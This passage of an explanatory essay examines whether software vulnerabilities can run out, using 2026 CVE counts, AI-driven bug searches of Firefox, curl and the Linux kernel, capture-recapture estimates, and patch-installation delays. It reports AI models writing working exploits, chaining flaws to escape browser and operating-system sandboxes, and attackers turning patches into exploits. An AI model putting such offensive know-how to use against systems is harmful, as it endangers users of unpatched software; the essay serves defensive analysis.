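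Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that they have merely built a machine for producing vulnerabilities. They reply that the proof concerns only whether an infinite set exists, not where its members come from. They also argue that each new module would qualify for its own CVE numbers, because someone could repair it without touching the others. Even if both replies succeed, the result has little bearing on ordinary programs, which do not write new faulty modules whenever somebody opens them. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that people may still be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a well-engineered program.

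They nevertheless say that the proof resolves the debate over whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. But the total across all possible programs can be infinite even if a particular browser has only six vulnerabilities. Schneier wanted to know whether fixing a vulnerability leaves attackers with noticeably fewer, and that depends on the software people actually use.

### Proofs that vulnerabilities are absent

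Formal verification aims to reduce the number of vulnerabilities to zero. Engineers state precisely what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that the code complies on every possible run. Spring describes how Microsoft used this method on the code that interprets network messages in the Windows Virtual Switch, which eliminated many classes of vulnerability from that component. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, researchers wrote parts of an aviation system in programming languages restricted to make such proofs easier. This led to a working prototype helicopter from Boeing.

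These cases show that a real component can have zero vulnerabilities of a specified type. But the proof covers only what the engineers specified, and a program that faithfully implements a bad design is still vulnerable. Researchers have found vulnerabilities or ambiguities in the written specifications of PDF files and industrial control systems. A verified component may also exchange data with unverified ones. Verifying old code is harder than developing a program and its proof together, so the method does little for the huge amount of software already in use.

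### What the 2026 CVE count measures

People have lately been finding vulnerabilities much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an association of security response teams, had expected far fewer. In February it forecast about 60,000 for the year, though it told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of more than 118,000. In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000.

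Putting the totals for the two years into Geer's removal formula gives a stock of minus 44,500 vulnerabilities. A stock can't be negative, and the formula gives this result because the searchers changed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 reports to searches with AI. Anthropic's search programme accounts for only 442 of them, and the rest come from many other researchers and companies. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) cites FIRST's forecasters, who also attribute the rise to changes in how people find and report vulnerabilities, and see no broad decline in software quality. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a claim that people had found 3% of all recorded critical bugs in a single month, to which a reader replied that the bugs had probably been there all along.

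This suggests that earlier searches had left a large stock behind, but it does not show how much is left now. The totals also depend on who reports what:

- **More issuers:** more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks attacks on software, warns against reading all of the growth as new danger.
- **Old and neglected code:** APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that issuers have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time.
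- **Different definitions:** the developers of Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, assign numbers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". This policy made them the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025, as jericho (2026), in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro*, recounts.
- **Limited staff:** people have to check and process each report. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, a dip in the count often means that they were on holiday or ill.

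Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 2,308 CVEs for Linux and 843 for Microsoft in the first half of 2026, but he complains that other software makers submit only the vulnerabilities they choose to. The figures therefore cannot show that Linux is nearly three times as vulnerable as Microsoft's products.

Attackers exploit only a small share of reported vulnerabilities. VulnCheck lists 1,363 of the year's CVEs as exploited, about 1.4%, and says this share has stayed stable. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted just 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months. The gap shows that even counts of exploited vulnerabilities depend on the catalogue. A CVE number also doesn't mean that a flaw has been fixed,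 and many reported flaws still have no patch.

### Cryptography, where experts have searched longest

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If long scrutiny can exhaust the flaws in anything, it could plausibly do so in cryptography, because the methods are short compared with an operating system and researchers publish them so that others can try to break them. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and pose no immediate threat to the public.

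*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much searching the discoveries took or how many similar weaknesses might remain. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record, December 2026). Human experts had therefore missed usable flaws despite decades of attempts, and a different kind of searcher found them, much as happened with the bug in *Q\*bert* after decades of play.

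Formal verification of the software would not have helped, because a program can implement a weak method correctly. A patch cannot correct the mathematics either, so users have to switch to a different method, such as NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say that these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies have moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

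AI that is better at finding flaws can also strengthen the evidence that a system is secure. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) describes four papers on lattice cryptography, written by an internal AI model at Anthropic and published by the company on 30 November. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. One paper presents a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems with computer-checked proofs. Such proofs can be a better reason to trust a system than a long series of failed attacks.

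The attack would need a quantum computer and works on certain lattices with extra structure. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break NIST's lattice-based standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

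## Firefox and curl, searched repeatedly by stronger AI models

Robert Graham argued that vulnerabilities are sparse in heavily studied programs. If so, a new searcher should find few of them there. Searches by AI models in 2026 tested this prediction on two such programs, Firefox and curl. Firefox is a web browser with hundreds of millions of users, and its maker, Mozilla, has a team that attacks it to find weaknesses. curl is a free program that transfers data over networks, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Both programs changed between searches, but the models improved much faster, so differences in what they found probably reflect their ability to find vulnerabilities more than the number present.

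### Three searches of Firefox

In February Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. It began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code that websites send to the browser. After twenty minutes the model reported a memory error that could let an attacker overwrite data. While Anthropic's researchers were checking and submitting that error, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. In two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which contained 22 vulnerabilities. That was more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

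Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that search. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that one such bug in a well-defended program would have been a "red-alert in 2025".

In November OpenAI announced that its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found another 81 flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought.

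The 81 include only high-severity vulnerabilities, so the fall from 271 is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic describes the 14 from February as almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of roughly 70 to 80 for that year. GPT-6 Cyber therefore found about as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, even though Mythos Preview had already searched the browser.

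Mozilla attributes the jump to the models' different way of searching. Its own team had relied largely on fuzzing, so the parts of Firefox that are hard to fuzz got less attention. The best human researchers find what fuzzers miss by reasoning about the source code, but few people can do this, and it takes them a long time. Mozilla has years of experience with such researchers' work and judges Mythos Preview to be "every bit as capable" as they are.

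Mozilla says its team has been working around the clock on repairs since February, and it advises other software makers to be ready to put everything else aside. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June.

In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint describes a test in which seven publicly available models searched for the same critical vulnerability in Chrome's JavaScript engine, one that was not in their training data. Because only the model changed, the test isolates the effect of a better searcher. The best of the earlier models spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the flaw. In July a model found it for $43, and by September one could find it in 13 minutes for about $4. Xint sells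 this kind of search and picked a flaw it knew was there, so these prices are not what an attacker would pay to find an unknown one, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

### Why the Firefox counts do not reveal the stock

Geer's removal method needs two equal searches, so it fails for Firefox as it did for the CVE totals. The second search found twelve times as many vulnerabilities as the first, which gives an estimated total of minus two. The next pair of searches, which found 271 and 81, gives a plausible estimate of about 387, of which 35 would remain. That estimate is no more reliable than the negative one, because the AI model and the severities counted had both changed between searches, and the effort probably had too.

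Someone might try to rescue the method by allowing for the better searcher. Suppose the first model finds a fraction p of the N vulnerabilities present, and the second finds k times that fraction of those that remain. Then n₁ = pN and n₂ = kp(N − n₁), which gives:

N = kn₁² / (kn₁ − n₂)

When k is 1, this is the ordinary removal formula. For catches of 22 and 271, the estimate depends almost entirely on the value of k:

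| How many times better the second searcher is (k) | Estimated stock |
|---|---|
| 12.4 | 3,334 |
| 12.5 | 1,513 |
| 13 | 419 |
| 13.3 | 298 |

Researchers could estimate k by testing both models on known vulnerabilities. But they would have to measure k to within a few per cent, and known vulnerabilities may be easier to find than unknown ones.

A sounder estimate needs equally capable searchers to work separately on the same version of a program, with the same budget, before anyone fixes what they find. The overlap between their lists then indicates how much they all missed. Mozilla repaired the 271 vulnerabilities as quickly as it could, which was right for its users but meant that later models could not find them again in the updated code. Researchers could still run GPT-6 Cyber on the version of Firefox from before those repairs and count how many of the 271 it found, but its training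 data might have included information about the repairs. Anthropic had the same doubt when Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox vulnerabilities, so it moved on to searching for new ones.

The security company Echo has run something close to the right experiment on other software. It gave three models the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, the same search procedure and the same checks. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats and false alarms. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 100 of these issues were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

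The models found an average of about 47.7 issues each, and pairs of models had an average of about 7.7 in common. The capture-recapture formula gives a rough total of 47.7² / 7.7, or about 296 issues, so the three models together would have missed about 175. If each model had an independent 16% chance of finding any given issue, the expected split would be 101 issues found by one model, 19 by two and 1 by all three, almost exactly matching Echo's results.

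The close fit is weaker support than it seems, because the estimate was calculated from the same numbers. The published totals also combine three projects, and the models were not equally good at them. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one, while Mythos did best overall. Such differences reduce the overlap between the models' findings and make the estimate too high, whereas easy issues that every model notices make it too low. Still, a defender who has checked a program with one model has little reason to think an attacker with another will find nothing. GLM-5.3, which cost $22 to run against $303 for Mythos, found real issues that Mythos had missed.

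### One vulnerability in curl, then dozens

The same family of models at first found almost nothing in curl. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos scan that someone with access to the model had run for him. The scan covered roughly 176,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's security team spent several hours reviewing them and found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty non-security bugs, nearly all of them genuine.

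Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, though he considers AI in general far better at finding security flaws than older code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities, so they had found the easier flaws before Mythos was used. People had also been fuzzing and auditing curl for years, and its developers had rewritten each line about four times on average.

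Veracode's searches produce a rate of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, which predicts about 18 in a program of curl's size. That looked too high after the May scan, but too low after later releases. curl had published 188 vulnerabilities by the time of the scan. Version 8.22.0 fixed nine, bringing the total to 215. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that version 8.23.0, due on 14 October, would fix another 22.

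If the totals count the same thing, curl's developers dealt with 49 vulnerabilities in about five months, or 0.28 per thousand lines. Some may have been in code written after May. Even so, curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and it probably contained more than twice as many vulnerabilities as the rule of thumb predicts, after people had spent years removing the easy ones. Veracode's rate measures what its tools find, and other searchers found more.

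One of the 22 was high severity, a rating that curl had given to only two vulnerabilities since 2021. Stenberg brought the release forward by a few weeks because of it. If it was already in the code in May, the Mythos scan and every earlier tool and auditor missed it. But this was only one scan, and a more thorough search with the same model might have done better.

Stenberg's announcement does not name the people or tools that found the 22. In May he had said that security researchers were using AI extensively and sending curl many high-quality reports, so AI probably helped find many of the 22. But unlike the increase for Firefox, curl's can't be credited to a particular model.

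The number of fixes in each release also depends on when the maintainers accept reports. curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July because the number of reports had worn them out. Stenberg expected a rush in August, with more duplicates than usual. If most of the new reports were duplicates, that would suggest the searchers were running out of vulnerabilities they could find, while a steady flow of different ones would suggest that many remained.

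Maintainers spend much of their time checking reports, as the four rejected findings in May show. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme in which security engineers review what the company's models find in open-source software and help with the repairs. This review may reduce the number of reports that maintainers receive and increase the share worth reading.

### Mozilla's claim that the defects can run out

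In April, Mozilla concluded from its 271 repairs that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will at last be able to find them all. Until then, Mozilla argues, software makers had accepted that they could not eliminate every exploit and had tried only to make exploits very expensive. Attackers had the advantage because they needed only one vulnerability and could spend months of expert labour finding it, while defenders had to protect the whole program with tools that missed what an expert could see. If a machine can find everything an expert can, discovery becomes cheap for defenders too, and the attackers' advantage shrinks.

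For this to work, the models must match human experts, and there must be no further vulnerabilities that only a future model could discover. On the first point, Mozilla has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. On the second, it has seen no bug from the model that an elite researcher could not have found. Mozilla disagrees with commentators who expect later models to uncover kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand. It argues that Firefox's modular design, which lets people reason about whether each part is correct, limits how complicated its bugs can be.

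Few people would dispute that any given version of Firefox has a finite number of defects, but they disagree about whether anyone can find them all. Mozilla's comparison cannot rule out vulnerabilities that both human experts and Mythos Preview miss, because these would not appear on either list. For decades, experts missed the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, although those weaknesses are mathematical and unrelated to how a browser's modules fit together.

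The 81 vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Cyber found are a more direct test of Mozilla's claim. They do not refute it, since Mozilla wrote in April that its work was unfinished. But unless most of them entered Firefox after April, a model as good as the best human researchers had left dozens of serious vulnerabilities undiscovered. If Mozilla is right, later searches of the same code will find fewer and fewer vulnerabilities even as the models improve. A single drop, from an unknown number of high-severity vulnerabilities in April to 81 by November, is too little evidence to establish that trend.

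These counts may also miss some kinds of defect. Opus 4.6 searched Firefox with tools that confirmed each find, and a crash is especially clear confirmation of a bug. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how a program should behave, and the program often keeps running normally. For example, an online shop might accept the same refund request twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Programs that models have already searched for crashes may therefore still have many logic bugs.

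Mozilla raises one problem itself, in a footnote. As AI takes on more of the programming, software may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs may become more complex as fast as the models get better at finding them, or faster. A simple calculation shows why new code is so important. Suppose each release adds a new vulnerabilities, and the search that follows finds a fraction q of all those present. The number left after each search settles at:

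a(1 − q) / q

Suppose, as an invented example, that each release adds 20 new vulnerabilities and a search then finds half of those present. In the long run, about 20 remain after each search. A search that finds 90% leaves about two. If AI-written code then raised the number of new vulnerabilities to 200 per release, the 90% search would leave about 22, slightly more than the 50% search left when each release added 20. The number remaining reaches zero only if programmers stop adding vulnerabilities or the search catches every one.

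Mozilla has changed how it counts bugs, so published advisories will not settle the question. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under a single CVE number and now issues a separate advisory for each bug. A release that fixes 40 such errors now adds 40 to the count, where it would previously have added one. Mozilla has also released Firefox more often since September, which spreads the fixes over more versions. The change in counting does not affect the comparison between 22, 271 and 81, because those figures count individual vulnerabilities.

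### From a bug to a working exploit

An attacker who has found a vulnerability still needs an exploit. Firefox makes exploitation difficult by running each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually has to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with another that allows escape from the sandbox.

In February Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the bugs it had reported to Mozilla and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. The model succeeded in two cases after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had turned off some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that finding bugs was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them, and predicted that the gap would not last.

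Within weeks, Mythos Preview had produced 181 working Firefox exploits. These were successful attempts, not 181 different vulnerabilities. If the model worked from the same 112 reports, it must have exploited some bugs more than once. Anthropic also describes a separate case in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

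The clearest figure for the share of vulnerabilities that become exploits comes from the Linux kernel. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes a chain of AI agents that OpenAI built to search the kernel. Scout agents picked out promising parts of the code, and analyst agents looked there for suspicious logic. Other agents then tried to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, which confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities. Exploit agents tried to exploit these despite the kernel's modern defences and succeeded with 948, or 55%.

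OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, which is about $1,280 per exploited vulnerability (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). People were already discussing about a third of the vulnerabilities in public (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 with the same set-up.

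All 948 exploits let someone who can already run programs on a Linux machine take full control of it. None of them gets an outsider onto the machine, so an attacker from the internet would first need a separate way in. After that, the attacker needs only one exploit that works, so patching against 900 of them would not protect a machine if any of the other 48 affected it.

The share of vulnerabilities a model can exploit varies widely with the target and the help it gets. On ExploitGym, a test in which the model must exploit a specified vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) also reports that the model succeeded 40.3% of the time on web applications whose source code it could not see, and 95% of the time on tasks based on vulnerabilities in three widely used programs,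 GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins.

The kernel results suggest that attackers use so few of the catalogued vulnerabilities partly because writing exploits has taken scarce skill and they have had enough easier options, not because the rest are harmless. As exploits become easier to write, attackers may find more of the known vulnerabilities worth using against unpatched systems.

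## How quickly known vulnerabilities are fixed

A vulnerability remains useful to attackers until the owners of the affected machines install a patch. Karl Sims could correct an error in his own simulator and start a new run without it. With ordinary software, one person may find the flaw and another check it, then the maintainers have to write and release a patch, and thousands or millions of owners have to install it. AI has sped up discovery far more than the later steps, so how long a fix takes now depends mostly on people.

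### From discovery to installation

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running record of vulnerabilities its Claude models find in open-source software. As of 2 November, the record covered a year of discoveries and reports to 680 projects.

| Step | Findings | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | Nobody has independently checked most of them |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Not a random sample, because the most serious get priority |
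| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 without outside review, some of which may be false alarms |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Means only that a maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | Does not show how many users installed the patch |

The reported findings include some that had not been confirmed. Outside reviewers checked 1,862 of them, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. About 4,100 confirmed findings had therefore not gone to maintainers through the review process. Some duplicate earlier reports by other people, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it and its partners don't have the capacity to report them.

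The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. If the same share of all candidates were real, there would be about 35,800 vulnerabilities, but the share may differ for less serious candidates. The models' severity ratings are less reliable than their discoveries. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that of 1,752 checked findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were that severe. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would sometimes fix a minor flaw before a serious one.

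Reviewing the findings is one cause of delay. The firms had reviewed at least about 1,750 by late May, so they reviewed at most about 4,600 more by November, or 860 a month. About 28,400 candidates had not been reviewed or sent directly to a maintainer. At 860 a month, reviewing them would take nearly three years, even if the models found nothing else.

Maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported findings by November, but this is not a final rate, because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical vulnerability at two weeks. That average probably covers only finished patches, which would leave out the reports that have been open longest. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic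 to send reports more slowly.

Some of the delay is deliberate. By convention, people who find a vulnerability publish its details 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. This gives users time to update before attackers learn how the flaw works. Until then, Anthropic's record contains little more than a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can't work out the flaw from the fingerprint, but they can use it to check the details once they are published.

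Installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and the telecommunications company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. According to CyberScoop, the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. Since most of the vulnerabilities were not fully fixed during the study, the median presumably covers only those that were, and understates the usual delay.

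As CPO Magazine points out, Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI, so AI did not cause this decline. Organisations were already falling behind when the number of known exploited vulnerabilities they had to patch rose by half.

### How a patch reveals the flaw it removes

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers what was wrong. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a 64-character space without checking the name's length. The patch adds a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that a longer name will overwrite part of the memory in an older copy.

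Attackers can find a flaw by looking at what its patch changes. The changed code in open-source software is often public before most users receive the new release. For other software, attackers can compare the compiled program before and after the patch. Leaving the flaw out of the release notes doesn't prevent this, because a patch sent to millions of customers also reaches attackers.

With AI, these comparisons take less work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6.

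Google suggests that n-days account for most of the increase, and its other figures support this. Attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If these averages cover the same vulnerabilities as the totals, the number of n-days rose from 2.6 to 6.6 a month, accounting for four of the seven additional vulnerabilities a month. Zero-days would still make up about three-fifths of the 2026 total.

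Google Threat Intelligence Group's definition of a zero-day is slightly broader than the one used in most of this discussion. It includes any vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available, even if the maker already knows about it and is working on a fix. A reported flaw can therefore become a zero-day if the maker is slow to patch it and attackers exploit it first.

Google's researchers say attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits. According to Greig, the researchers think this may be easier for attackers than discovering new zero-days. In at least one case, described in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), an AI system exploited already patched vulnerabilities without human input.

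The total of 141 is small partly because Google counts only what its own researchers and sources observe. Zero Day Clock shows that catalogues of exploited flaws added 674 vulnerabilities during the same eight months, though attackers may have started using some of them earlier. The year-to-year rise in Google's count is therefore more informative than the total.

### Days to attack and weeks to patch

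Mandiant, a security company that is part of Google, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at minus seven days, so the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

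This figure is a mean, so a few long-running zero-days can change it a lot. If attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities ten days after their patches and one 160 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days, even though owners had ten days to act in nine of the ten cases. Mandiant's average also covers only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which are a small minority, so it doesn't measure how soon an attack will follow a typical patch.

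More recent figures also suggest that owners often have only days to fix a flaw before attackers use it. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the security company Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026. Early that year, the AI research agent Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. According to Greig, one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven. An organisation that took 43 days to fix it, the median Verizon reports, would have been exposed to all six groups for more than five weeks.

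Because attackers use so few vulnerabilities, defenders can shorten this exposure by patching the most dangerous ones first. But they have to identify those, and AI is finding more candidates. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Markovic notes Google's explanation that researchers direct AI at sensitive systems, so the difference may come from where people search rather than from what the models are especially good at finding.

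### Old flaws and devices that nobody patches

The median time to patch a flaw doesn't show how long the slowest owners take. Suppose a million devices share a flaw, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable devices every 43 days. After a year, about 2,800 are still vulnerable. Now suppose 5% of the devices never get a patch and owners patch the others at the same rate. The median rises only from 43 days to 46, but about 52,600 devices are still vulnerable after a year, nearly 19 times as many.

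In March 2017 Microsoft patched the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency had developed. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world between computers that still lacked the patch, and disrupted hospitals across England.

Attackers still try to exploit flaws that old. Zero Day Clock shows attacks made in the first week of September 2026 on honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. The targets included a 2017 vulnerability in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web code, and flaws from 2018 and 2019 in network equipment from Fortinet and Citrix. These attempts don't show how many real machines are still vulnerable. Software can try an old exploit on millions of addresses at very little cost, so an attacker can profit even if it almost never works.

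Some owners cannot patch their router or camera because its maker has stopped supporting it. The device then remains vulnerable until someone replaces it or disconnects it from the internet. Equipment that connects a network to the internet is especially useful to attackers, and Greig reports that 14% of the vulnerabilities exploited from January to August 2026 affected such equipment or security appliances.

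Patching a device doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who is already inside. Kutscher describes spies who hide in routers and other network devices, where ordinary detection software usually doesn't run. One of their programs, BRICKSTORM, has remained in victims' networks for nearly 400 days and often survives restarts and standard repairs. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover the intrusion, they can no longer see how it began.

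### When discovery outruns repair

Known vulnerabilities accumulate when people find them faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose a program gains 100 vulnerabilities a month, and searchers find 5% of the undiscovered ones each month. The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. Maintainers who can fix 150 a month can keep up with the 100 that searchers find.

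Now suppose a better searcher finds vulnerabilities at a rate of 50% of the stock per month. The undiscovered stock falls towards 200, where discoveries again match the 100 new vulnerabilities a month. If the search is continuous and *t* is the number of months since it improved:

undiscovered stock = 200 + 1,800 e^(−t/2)

Discoveries come in at half this number per month, starting at 1,000. Subtracting the 150 monthly fixes and adding up the difference gives the number of known but unfixed vulnerabilities:

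backlog = 1,800(1 − e^(−t/2)) − 50t

| Months after the change | Undiscovered | Known but unfixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,292 | 658 | 1,950 |
| 3 | 602 | 1,248 | 1,850 |
| 6 | 290 | 1,410 | 1,700 |
| 12 | 204 | 1,196 | 1,400 |
| 24 | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| 36 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The backlog peaks near 1,400 after about six months and clears after three years. But the total number of unfixed vulnerabilities falls by 50 a month from the start, because maintainers fix 150 and programmers add 100. Maintainers could have fixed 50 more a month before the better searcher was introduced, but nobody was finding enough vulnerabilities.

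The months in between can still be more dangerous than the years before, because the stock of flaws falls slowly while an attacker with the same searcher can immediately find flaws ten times as fast. The attacker can use a vulnerability whether or not the maintainers already have it on their list. A leak of the list would also give attackers hundreds of flaws without any search.

If maintainers could fix 300 vulnerabilities a month, the backlog would peak near 800 and clear in about nine months. Doubling their capacity from 150 to 300 cuts the wait to a quarter because it raises the monthly surplus of fixes over new vulnerabilities from 50 to 200. If they could fix only 90 a month, the backlog would never clear.

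The order of repairs also matters. If a fifth of the vulnerabilities are severe and the maintainers always fix those first, the backlog of severe vulnerabilities never exceeds about 15 and disappears in about six weeks. This assumes that the severity ratings are right, but many of the model ratings in Anthropic's May check were wrong.

The model leaves out installation, so it describes the program's latest version and not the copies people are running. It also assumes that fixes are harmless. If one fix in ten introduced a new vulnerability after the change, the backlog would shrink by only 35 vulnerabilities a month and take more than four years to clear.

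### Outages linked to rushed patches

In November 2026, a series of outages drew attention to the risk of patches breaking systems. Within a week, Microsoft 365 email failed for millions of people, US aviation authorities grounded flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. The NSA's classified network and some Apple services also went down.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the NSA blamed US outages on hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people who knew of private talks with members of Congress. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches.

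The evidence does not support a single explanation for the outages. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the official accounts. At an aviation facility in Arkansas, work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages resulted separately from maintenance and technical changes. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC that nobody had fully explained them.

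Microsoft's outage is a poor example of a rushed fix. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) traces it to a July update that fixed an earlier problem. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company had tested it under heavy load, but only on older and weaker machines, where the defect was less likely to appear. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect caused failures when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak.

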